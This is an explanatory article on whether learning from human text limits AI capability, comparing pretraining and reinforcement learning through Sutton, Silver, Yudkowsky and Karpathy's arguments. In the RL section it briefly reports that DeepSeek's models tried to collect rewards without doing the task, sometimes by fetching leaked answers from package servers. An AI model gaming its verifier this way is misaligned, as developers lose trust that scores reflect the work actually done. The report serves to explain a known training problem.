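# Does learning from human text cap AI near human level? The observations that would tell, and the evidence from 2024 to 2026

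## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the bitter lesson

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, much of it written by people. Researchers disagree about whether learning from human text limits what the models can become. On the imitation-ceiling view, learning from human data stops producing gains near human level, and going further depends on systems that learn from their own experience. On the pretraining-as-general-method view, predicting human text is a general way to learn that improves with computing power, has no built-in limit at human level, and provides the right base for later training. The disagreement depends on details of how developers train these models.

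### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

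Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, and its purpose is to make these probabilities good. At every position in a huge collection of text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Jurafsky and Martin write the average over a sequence of T positions as

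$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is the token that came next and $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability the model gave it. For "all" followed by "the", the average is (0.82 + 0.26) / 2, or 0.54. The program then nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers this average. A model that has had this training and nothing else is a base model.

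Pretraining needs no human labels, because the next token in the text is the right answer at each position, so it can use trillions of tokens. The model also learns whatever the text contains. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", it has to learn some arithmetic, and from a sentence that says who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, it learns a fact about literature. Jurafsky and Martin also give the example "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men.

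Two features of pretraining matter to whether human text limits a model's ability. The target is always what the writer wrote, so if a web page contains a wrong sum, predicting the wrong sum gives the lowest loss. After each prediction, the program continues with the original text, whatever the model would have chosen, so pretraining provides no information about where the model's own output would have led. Neither feature settles how capable a model must become to predict well, and the two views disagree about that.

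### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the written target with a score. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a school problem in which Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. How many cups does he need? The answer is 90. In RL the model writes out its working and an answer, and a short program compares the final number with 90. The program returns a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

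The short program is a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without human judgement. Examples include answer keys, software test suites and proof checkers. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the expected reward R over outputs x that the model itself produces, which *Controllable AI* (2026) writes as $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$.

Developers often score attempts at the same problem against one another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose a model tries the birdseed problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, a plain right-or-wrong reward gives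 every attempt a score of zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is a good reason to start with a base model.

In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, so RL counts as learning from experience, meaning from data that a system generates by acting and observing the results. A strange proof that no person has ever written earns the full reward if the proof checker accepts it, whereas pretraining penalizes the model for favoring a strange continuation when the writer wrote something more ordinary.

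What the model learns then depends on the reward, and a verifier can check less than its designer wanted. Jurafsky and Martin describe training prompts that ask for an essay of more than 30 sentences containing the words "waste", "material" and "meal". A program can confirm that an essay meets these requirements without testing whether it is any good. DeepSeek's engineers frequently saw their models try to collect rewards without doing the task, sometimes by obtaining answers that had leaked through servers for software packages. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers commonly still use RL but base the reward on human judgement. People choose the better of two responses, and the model is rewarded for producing the preferred kind.

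### From base model to hybrid system

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage of training for a family of six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Pretraining took most of the computing power and covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages.

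Some of that was machine-written. The team's software produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, including maths solutions and rewritten versions of existing text. "Human text" is therefore a loose description of what a 2026 model learns from. A machine's rewrite of a web page is only indirectly human writing, and it isn't experience either, because the machine didn't act in the world or observe any results.

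A base model is awkward to use because it continues documents rather than following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity, presumably because lists of such requests are common on the web. Later training has to make the model do what the user wants.

For the K2 Team's largest model, this began with "mid-training", which applied the same prediction objective to about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. The team then used RL to train five separate copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated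 user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five sets of parameters into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is again next-token prediction, but on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The longest chain of RL runs took 4.7 days, and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

The order of fine-tuning and RL varies. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), fine-tuning comes first, again with a separate expert for each domain, and one final model then learns to match the experts. For the later V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, then put most of its post-training effort into making RL tasks. Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a verification system. For coding tasks, AI agents take a public software project, pick a starting point and write tests, some of which fail at first and must pass once the model has finished.

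Nearly all leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hybrids, pretrained largely on human text and then trained further with RL. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, though more computing power for pretraining also continues to help. This shift doesn't show that pretraining had come near a limit, because developers may have found RL a cheaper way to make the next improvement.

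### The bitter lesson

People on both sides of the argument appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He explains this by the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computing power becomes available, and the programs that benefit are the ones with a general method for using it.

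He supports this with four cases. Most chess researchers worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, neural networks with very little built-in knowledge replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

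Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. Later the approach stops improving and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning, the two methods he thinks can make use of any amount of computation. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

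"The Bitter Lesson" generalizes from a handful of cases that its author picked, and it gives no way to tell in advance when a knowledge-heavy approach will stall. It works better as a prior than as a proof, but even as a prior it doesn't clearly apply to language models.

### Why language models fit the lesson both ways

Judged by the history of their field, language models look like a fifth case of Sutton's pattern. Jurafsky and Martin recount how symbolic approaches dominated work on language from roughly 1965 until the early 1990s, and how breaking sentences down into their grammatical structure used to be a crucial step in extracting meaning. Modern models do without that step and are given no grammar, yet researchers who examine their internal workings find that they represent sentence structure. A general objective and a great deal of computation replaced decades of hand-built linguistics.

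But the trillions of tokens of training text are themselves human knowledge, so a pretrained model contains what people have discovered about as literally as a machine could. Sutton's essay did not distinguish knowledge that a researcher writes into a program from knowledge that the program absorbs from data people produced. The speech recognisers he counts as a success learned from human data, in the form of huge sets of recordings of people talking, while the Go programs learned from games they had played against themselves.

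The distinction matters once data runs short. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best model size and the best number of training tokens each grow roughly as the square root of the computing budget. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore calls for about ten times as much text. A program that learns by self-play doesn't need outside material, because it can use the extra computation to play more games. Synthetic text like the K2 Team's may stretch the supply, but how far it can go beyond what people already knew is a separate question.

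Sutton has left open whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, calling it "an interesting question" in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had pointed out that people used the essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton said that they use massive computation and will scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If they do, language models would join the approaches that human knowledge helped for a while and then held back. The essay alone can't confirm this forecast.

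Whether human text sets a ceiling affects whether AI progress continues past human experts, and by which route. If it does set one, more pretraining would bring models up to about the level of the people who wrote the text, and further gains would come mainly where a system can act and something can score the result. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training. History and management, where few questions have an answer that a program can check, might stay near expert level for much longer. If learning to predict text has no such limit, more pretraining should keep improving models in all these subjects together. The answer also affects whether money is better spent on bigger pretraining runs or on environments and rewards. Models trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning make the question hard to settle, because one that outperforms experts could owe the result to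 either method or to the combination.

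## What each side claims and why

Each side makes several claims. Some people who expect human text to cap AI think imitation can't produce discoveries even in principle, and others think the supply of useful human data is running out. Sutton also predicts that systems that never relied on human text will eventually surpass those that did. On the other side, claims range from the view that human text is a good place to start to the view that prediction alone would be enough. The six claims need separate names because some from opposite sides are compatible.

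### The strict ceiling

The strict ceiling is the claim that learning from examples cannot, on its own, produce anything both new and good. Sutton argued for it in a speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery", which appeared online at the end of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*, he used an old researchers' joke about work that is novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton thinks that when a generative model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the texts or images it learned from, and that when the output is truly new, the model has no way to evaluate it. People call such new output a hallucination when the question is factual.

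Sutton divides discovery into variation (generating many candidates), evaluation (finding out how good each one is) and selective retention (keeping the best). He sees the same process in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. A pretrained model can produce variation because it picks tokens at random. But it doesn't test what it writes, so it has no basis for keeping one result over another, and a good new idea "flickers away and is lost".

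In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that some people suspected a bug. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the move in "Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason", an essay for *MIT Technology Review* in autumn 2026. One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from human games to predict a strong player's moves. According to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, this network put the chance of a professional playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because a separate search through thousands of branches of possible play found that it led to a better position.

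A program that simply sampled its moves from the prediction network would choose such a move about once in 10,000 tries. With a reliable test, the rarity matters much less. If each attempt has a probability p of being the good one, the chance that n attempts include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an imitator of human play has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular move on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of producing that move at least once in 30,000 attempts. But it is nearly useless for finding the move without a test that can pick it out from the other attempts, which is why Sutton puts so much weight on evaluation. AlphaGo's search was far more selective than this blind sampling.

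Graepel thinks today's language models resemble AlphaGo's prediction network without the search. He grants that they do better at mathematics and code when they write out intermediate steps, but he regards this as the same next-token prediction run for longer. He says they keep no explicit record of their beliefs and confidence levels that they could revise as evidence arrives. Their knowledge and their ways of using it are mixed together in the same parameters, and the reasoning they report is often made up afterwards and doesn't match how they reached the answer. He concludes that more scale will improve a model's intuition without giving it the ability to deliberate.

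David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all of these complaints apply to people, and asked whether he would count as able to reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people reason badly unaided, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method strictly. Duvenaud said that language models with similar tools would then apparently meet Graepel's definition.

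Duvenaud seems to be right about this, and Graepel's plan supports him. Graepel wants a system that records which claims are established, doubtful or ruled out, with an independent referee that scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes. He expects language models to propose the steps, so in his essay he is mostly arguing about what to add to a language model. Some of the essay is more about trust than ability. A doctor has good reason to want a diagnosis that someone can audit, but it may still be correct if nobody can.

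Sutton makes a similar allowance. The Decoder reports that he considers some systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the racing program GT-Sophy and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. His criticism applies to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run, so it excludes language models with search, a verifier or RL. Claude Code runs on models that Anthropic pretrained on text, so the strict ceiling doesn't limit hybrid systems.

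AlphaFold fits the list awkwardly because it learned mostly by supervised training on protein structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory. This suggests that learning from examples can produce something new and good, at least when the examples record nature rather than human opinion.

A harder problem for the strict ceiling is that people write down their evaluations too. The web is full of corrected proofs, book reviews and forum threads in which someone explains why the first answer was wrong. A model that learned to predict all this might learn to check its own work. In the 2025 interview, Patel mentioned models that start a maths problem one way, write that the approach is wrong and begin again. Sutton objected that an unexpected event makes no lasting change to such a model. RL had also probably encouraged this habit, which makes the example weaker evidence about what models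 learn from text alone. But if checks learned from text alone can pick out a model's better ideas, then either the strict ceiling is false, or such checks count as evaluation and the claim rules out very little. Sutton would need to say in advance what counts as an evaluator.

### The practical ceiling

The argument for a practical ceiling is that gains from human data are running out, whatever that data could teach in principle. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton made this case in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", but think that in isolation it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics". In mathematics, coding and science, they write, the knowledge that developers can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". They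 say developers have used most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that new theorems, technologies and breakthroughs lie outside existing data.

The remark about new theorems is close to the claim that there is a strict ceiling. The shortage of data is a separate problem, since it could hold back progress even if imitation had no limit in principle.

Silver and Sutton want data that improves as the agent gets stronger. They think a strong agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for producing synthetic text. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps getting new material suited to its current level. Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more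 by working with a proof checker.

By July 2026 Sutton was putting the point more strongly. In his keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), he called current AI very useful but said that the method of transferring knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit, and that current systems cannot discover knowledge for themselves. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the list in his May speech, unless he meant only systems that depend mainly on human data. He probably did, since he cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof in the same keynote as evidence that learning from experience works.

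Silver and Sutton describe another limit, which applies to RL when the reward comes from human judgement. Suppose a health assistant proposes two exercise plans, one conventional and one strange, and the strange one would work better. An expert comparing them on paper prefers the conventional plan, so training makes conventional plans more likely. If the reward had depended on the user's resting heart rate three months later, training would have favoured the strange plan. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling" because an agent that learns from raters can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate.

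Silver and Sutton object to judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences, but they still allow people to supply the reward. Someone who reports that a cake tasted good has eaten it, so the report is part of the agent's experience, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is only predicting the result. Silver and Sutton call rewards that come from consequences "grounded", and suggest exam results, profits, error rates and carbon dioxide measurements as sources. They don't expect any one of these to work for every goal. They sketch a scheme in which a neural network turns a user's goal, such as getting fitter, into a combination of measured signals, which is gradually corrected according to how satisfied the user is.

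The argument about raters is sound, but the ceiling it implies is human judgement, which can be well above human performance. Many people who can't play the piano can tell a good pianist from a mediocre one. An agent trained on the preferences of experts could therefore outperform those experts in fields where good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Researchers can test how far this goes.

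Silver and Sutton also use a thought experiment to illustrate how an agent could inherit ideas from the human thought it is trained on. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on that of 1,000 years ago in terms of theology, and one trained on that of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results to get beyond each way of thinking. Without similar contact with the world, they say, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

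### Succession

Succession is a forecast that experience-first systems, which get most or all of their skill from their own experience, will overtake the ones that start from human text. Sutton argued for this in the interview with Patel. He thinks language models learn the wrong thing, because they learn to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will respond if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it has no prediction in the sense that matters, because it won't learn from a surprising response.

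Sutton also thinks language models lack a goal. He sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal because it has no effect on the tokens that arrive. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so it makes no sense to call a model's knowledge a prior, which is an initial belief about some truth.

In the experience-first picture, an agent learns throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Everything it knows is a claim about this stream, which it can check against what comes next. Sutton sees animals as the model for this. He says that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the correct movements, and that "squirrels don't go to school". He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only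 a thin layer on top. A language model, by contrast, learns from a kind of training data that won't be available once it is in use.

None of this shows that starting from human text is a handicap. Patel pressed Sutton on why researchers shouldn't begin with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton conceded that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad". But he said it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to the approach based on human knowledge and lose to people with more scalable methods. He described this psychological explanation as speculation. So this part of the forecast depends on the pattern described in "The Bitter Lesson" continuing.

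The technology for succession is also incomplete. Sutton has proposed a design called Oak, in which agents begin without specialist knowledge, act, and build increasingly abstract concepts from the results. The Decoder reports that he regards reliable continual learning as its main missing part, since today's neural networks often lose old knowledge, or the ability to adapt, as they learn new things. Investors can now back his side of the argument, following the founding of Oak Lab and of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence.

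### No cap

One reply is that predicting human text can demand more ability than writing it, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made this case in 2023 with the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". The author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A model reads from left to right, so it has to work out 89 from 8633 alone.

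If the model can factor the number, it can give 89 a probability near 1, and its loss there is close to zero. If it can narrow the next number only to a prime below 100 and treats the 25 candidates as equally likely, its loss is ln 25, or about 3.2. After seeing 89, it needs only a division to get 97. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still produce the line easily, but nobody knows a practical way to predict it on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a predictor may need to be cleverer than the writer, though he did not expect language models to make such predictions.

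The same point appears in the formula for the loss. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token given the text so far, and q the probabilities that the model assigns. The expected loss is

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second measures how far the model falls short of one, and it reaches zero only when q equals p. Neither term takes a special value when the model becomes as capable as the writer.

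Ordinary text contains many passages that are harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists themselves may not have foreseen. An essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time. Human errors can also be hard to predict. A program can best predict that a particular pupil will forget to carry a digit, and what sum will result, if it has learned both the correct method and the pupil's habits.

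Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described text as a shadow of the processes that produced it and argued that a model learns about those processes by learning to predict text. In a 2023 interview he also suggested that a user might get more-than-human answers from such a model by asking what a person of exceptional insight and ability would do. Even if no such person has ever lived, a good enough model might extrapolate from the people whose writing it was trained on.

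*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) adds a historical example. Tycho Brahe spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's data to discover that the planets move in ellipses. A program trained to predict Brahe's tables would have a lower loss if it also found the ellipses, even though Brahe never wrote about them.

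This is a good answer to the thought experiment about ancient reasoners as long as their writings include the right measurements, since prediction couldn't supply measurements that nobody had made.

Critics of the no-cap argument mostly accept that perfect prediction would take superhuman ability, but they doubt that this tells us much about real models. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, compared prediction to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games, as random play would, hasn't begun to do that. The game's extreme difficulty therefore doesn't show how clever the program is. Real models also have limited capacity, and because the loss is averaged over all text, they may lower it more by improving slightly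 on common sentences than by learning to factor numbers for a few web pages.

Christiano also asked where a model's useful thinking comes from. A model might think well in order to predict what a person would say, or it might reach correct conclusions by predicting, and so copying, useful steps of human reasoning. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of the outcome of a news story with its prediction of what a person would say while reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second approach gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human thought. He expected each approach to be better in some respects, and thought the copying of human steps would matter most for economically useful work until models became much stronger.

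A model whose reasoning mainly copies human steps could stall near human level while its loss kept falling. It would keep getting better at rare facts and writing styles, but the reasoning people use it for might stop improving.

A model's output can also fall short of what it has learned. A model trained on human chess games naturally produces the move a human player would make, blunders included. A user might get stronger play if the training records gave each game's winner before its moves, since the user could then begin the prompt by stating that White wins. Text often reports an outcome before the events that led to it, so this method isn't limited to chess. But the model would still be extrapolating from human games, while a chess engine chooses moves because they win. The no-cap argument establishes that the training objective has no built-in stopping point. Getting superhuman work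 out of a trained model takes a further step, and Sutskever's suggestion is only one guess about how to do it.

### Foundation

According to the foundation claim, pretraining only supplies the starting point that makes later RL possible. In the interview, Patel said imitation gives a model a reasonable prior about how to approach problems, so it sometimes gets answers right and developers can then train it on experience. As evidence, he pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL on top of pretraining, and asked why the same approach couldn't extend to other subjects.

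The argument depends on how rare successes are at the start, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The formula for finding a good move also gives the chance of at least one success in a group of eight. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, that chance is 90%. It drops to about 8% if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and to about 1 in 125,000 if it succeeds once in a million.

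A network with random parameters would do far worse. If it chose among 100,000 tokens at random, its chance of writing one particular 20-token solution would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Even if a trillion trillion solutions were acceptable, its chance of writing any of them would be 1 in 10⁷⁶. At those odds, the first reward would take far too long to arrive. Pretraining avoids that wait by making acceptable solutions much more likely.

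However, an experience-first system has ways around the problem. A Go program that plays against itself gets useful rewards from its first game, because its opponent is equally weak and one side always wins. As the program improves, so does its opponent. In other fields, developers could start with very easy tasks and gradually make them harder. The case for starting from human text is strongest where nobody knows how to arrange such a progression, as with running a company or writing a large piece of software from a vague request.

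Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, answered Sutton's animal comparison in "Animals vs Ghosts", an essay of October 2025. Animals don't learn everything from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within hours, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have provided most of the ability. AI developers have no practical way to rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute that gives a network useful initial parameters before RL begins.

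He calls these systems ghosts because developers distil them from humanity's documents, and he agrees with Sutton that they are not a pure application of the bitter lesson. With further training they might become more like animals, or they might equally remain a different kind of intelligence, as planes are different from birds.

Patel compared AI's imitation of human text to the way people learn from their culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has studied skills such as Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for any one person to work out by reasoning. Each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". In a follow-up essay that October, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which is finite but which a civilisation may need to reach the stage where it can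 build something better. He also argued that imitation and RL are more closely related than Sutton allows.

Sutton argues that a language model can't have a prior because it has no truth to have a prior about. This objection is strong against a base model but much weaker against a hybrid, where a verifier provides a standard for right and wrong answers. Sutton himself said that in RL, reward defines the right thing to do, so people can provide knowledge about it and the system can check that knowledge. This is close to what supporters of the foundation claim want to do with pretraining.

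Sutton treated mathematics as a separate case, where he thinks a system works out the consequences of assumptions much as a planner does. In the physical world, in his view, an agent has to learn from experience what its actions lead to. This distinction is consistent with a compromise in which pretraining is a good foundation for proofs and programs but a poor one for robots or laboratory work. Sutton didn't propose that compromise, but his reasons support it better than they support rejecting language models in general.

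### Sufficiency

The most ambitious claim for pretraining is that scaling up prediction alone, without RL, would carry AI past human experts. This doesn't follow from the no-cap argument. A training objective can keep rewarding improvement even when further improvement is too expensive or the text needed for it doesn't exist. If the K2 Team's run on 15.1 trillion tokens balanced model size and training data well, then by the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, a run with 100 times the computing power would need about 150 trillion tokens.

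None of the main defenders of pretraining holds the sufficiency view. Patel told Sutton that supporters of language models would also expect the "overwhelming amount of compute in the future" to go into learning from experience, but that, unlike Sutton, they expect this learning to start from language models. Karpathy treats pretraining as an initial stage. Sutskever came closest to the sufficiency view in 2023, when he explained how prediction alone might lead beyond human performance. But in a December 2024 talk he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing and there is only one internet. Yudkowsky argued about how hard the prediction task is, but did not claim that language models would master it.

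The claim that scale alone will be enough is still useful as a limiting case, because some criticism of language models, including part of Graepel's essay, is aimed at it. Evidence against this claim is not evidence against the no-cap or foundation claims.

### Which versions conflict

The practical ceiling and the foundation claim are compatible, and the best evidence comes from Silver and Sutton, who are on the ceiling side. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. They also praise DeepSeek's mathematical results from applying RL to a pretrained language model. They write that today's technology is a strong enough foundation for the agents they want, and they hope to combine the self-discovery of systems like AlphaZero with the generality that came from human data. Patel could agree with all of this, and someone who believes both claims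 would pretrain on human text until the returns diminished, then use most of the remaining computing power for RL. The leading companies describe their direction in roughly this way.

The strict ceiling is also compatible with the foundation claim. Sutton can say that pretraining supplies variation and a test suite supplies evaluation, and his praise for Claude Code implies something similar. His opponents here are the people who think there is no cap, and they disagree with him about what a model could do after training on prediction alone, with no reward and no outside check on its output. Most 2026 products have also had a lot of RL, so their abilities don't settle this disagreement.

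The succession claim conflicts with the foundation claim over which kind of system will do better in the long run. Both could be right at different times. Human text might be the best starting point for another ten years and then become a hindrance, as hand-written chess knowledge did. The two sides disagree most about what to do now. If Sutton is right, work on hybrids teaches researchers habits they will have to abandon. If Patel is right, researchers who start from nothing will spend years recovering knowledge already available on the web.

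## Which observations can tell the two views apart

A result, however impressive, helps decide between the two views only if it was more likely under one than the other. Readers therefore need to judge how likely it was under each view before it was known, and the answer depends on which of the six claims is in question.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference. For an observation E and two claims A and B, it is

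$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

or how probable E is if A is true, divided by how probable it is if B is true. Multiplying someone's earlier odds on A against B by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing E.

Suppose developers use 100 times as much computing power for pretraining, and base models get no better at expert-level questions. To use invented numbers, someone who believes in a practical ceiling might have given this result a 60% chance, and someone who believes there is no cap might have given it 15%. The result is then four times as likely if there is a practical ceiling. A reader who thought a practical ceiling was 50% likely should now think it 80% likely, and a reader who started at 20% should move to 50%.

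If the base models do improve, the ceiling claim must become less likely, because it would have become more likely if they had not. The ceiling claim gave improvement a probability of 0.4 and the no-cap claim gave it 0.85, a ratio of about 0.47, so a reader who started at even odds should now give the ceiling claim a probability of 32%.

Now suppose that a hybrid system proves a famous conjecture and a proof checker accepts the proof. With invented numbers again, a believer in the practical ceiling might have given this a probability of 0.80, because a verifier could supply the reward. A believer in the foundation claim might have given it 0.85, because pretraining supplied the starting point. The ratio is 0.94, which lowers a reader's belief in the practical ceiling from 50% to 48.5%. Even a remarkable proof would therefore do little to help choose between these two claims.

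Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16. But ten high scores from one model are not ten independent observations, because a single cause, such as a good batch of training data, could have raised them all.

These probabilities are judgements, since nobody can calculate them for real results. The main benefit of writing them down is that people have to say what their view predicted.

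### Five tests

The six claims give different answers to five questions. A claim that is missing from a cell makes no firm prediction there.

| Test | Imitation-ceiling predictions | Pretraining predictions | Result against a ceiling claim | Result against a pretraining claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a pure imitator exceed the people in its data? | Strict: only by averaging or pooling what they know. Practical: rarely, and with shrinking gains. | No cap: yes, with enough scale. Sufficiency: yes, in most subjects. | A base model beats the best person on individual questions, with no outside check. | Larger and larger imitators approach the best person and stop there. |
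| 2. Does progress slow near expert level? | Strict and practical: yes, for pretraining alone. Succession: hybrids slow eventually too. | No cap and sufficiency: nothing special happens at expert level. Foundation: hybrids keep improving even if pretraining slows. | Base models pass expert level without losing pace. | Base models slow at expert level in many subjects while computing power and data keep growing. If hybrids do too, foundation also suffers. |
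| 3. Do gains from RL depend on the quality of pretraining? | Succession: less and less as RL grows. | Foundation: yes, strongly. Sufficiency: RL adds little that more pretraining would not. | A better base model keeps its full advantage however much RL follows. | A poor base model, or a random network, catches up under the same RL. A large gain that only RL can supply counts against sufficiency. |
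| 4. Do models exceed experts where no verifier exists? | Strict: not without some form of evaluation. Practical: no, human judgement holds them back. Succession: only if they learn from consequences. | No cap and sufficiency: yes, as prediction improves. Foundation: yes, if skills carry over from subjects with verifiers. | Models beat experts on questions whose answers came to light only after training. | Models pull far ahead in maths and code but stay level with experts elsewhere for years. |
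| 5. Do experience-first systems overtake pretrained ones? | Succession: yes. | Foundation: not before hybrids have passed experts in most fields. Sufficiency: no. | Well-funded experience-first systems keep falling further behind hybrids. | An experience-first system beats the best hybrids across many fields with similar computing power. |

For the test of pure imitators, "exceed" can mean several things, some of them easy to achieve. Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four grades in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, and a simple example illustrates three of them. Suppose three people guess that a jar of 100 beans holds 90, 104 and 121. Their squared errors are 100, 16 and 441, an average of about 186. An imitator that gives their mean guess, 105, has a squared error of only 25. On this question it meets the weak grade, which requires beating the average person's error, and the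 medium grade, which requires matching the error of the group's averaged answer. It fails the strong grade, which requires matching or beating the best individual, because the person who guessed 104 did better.

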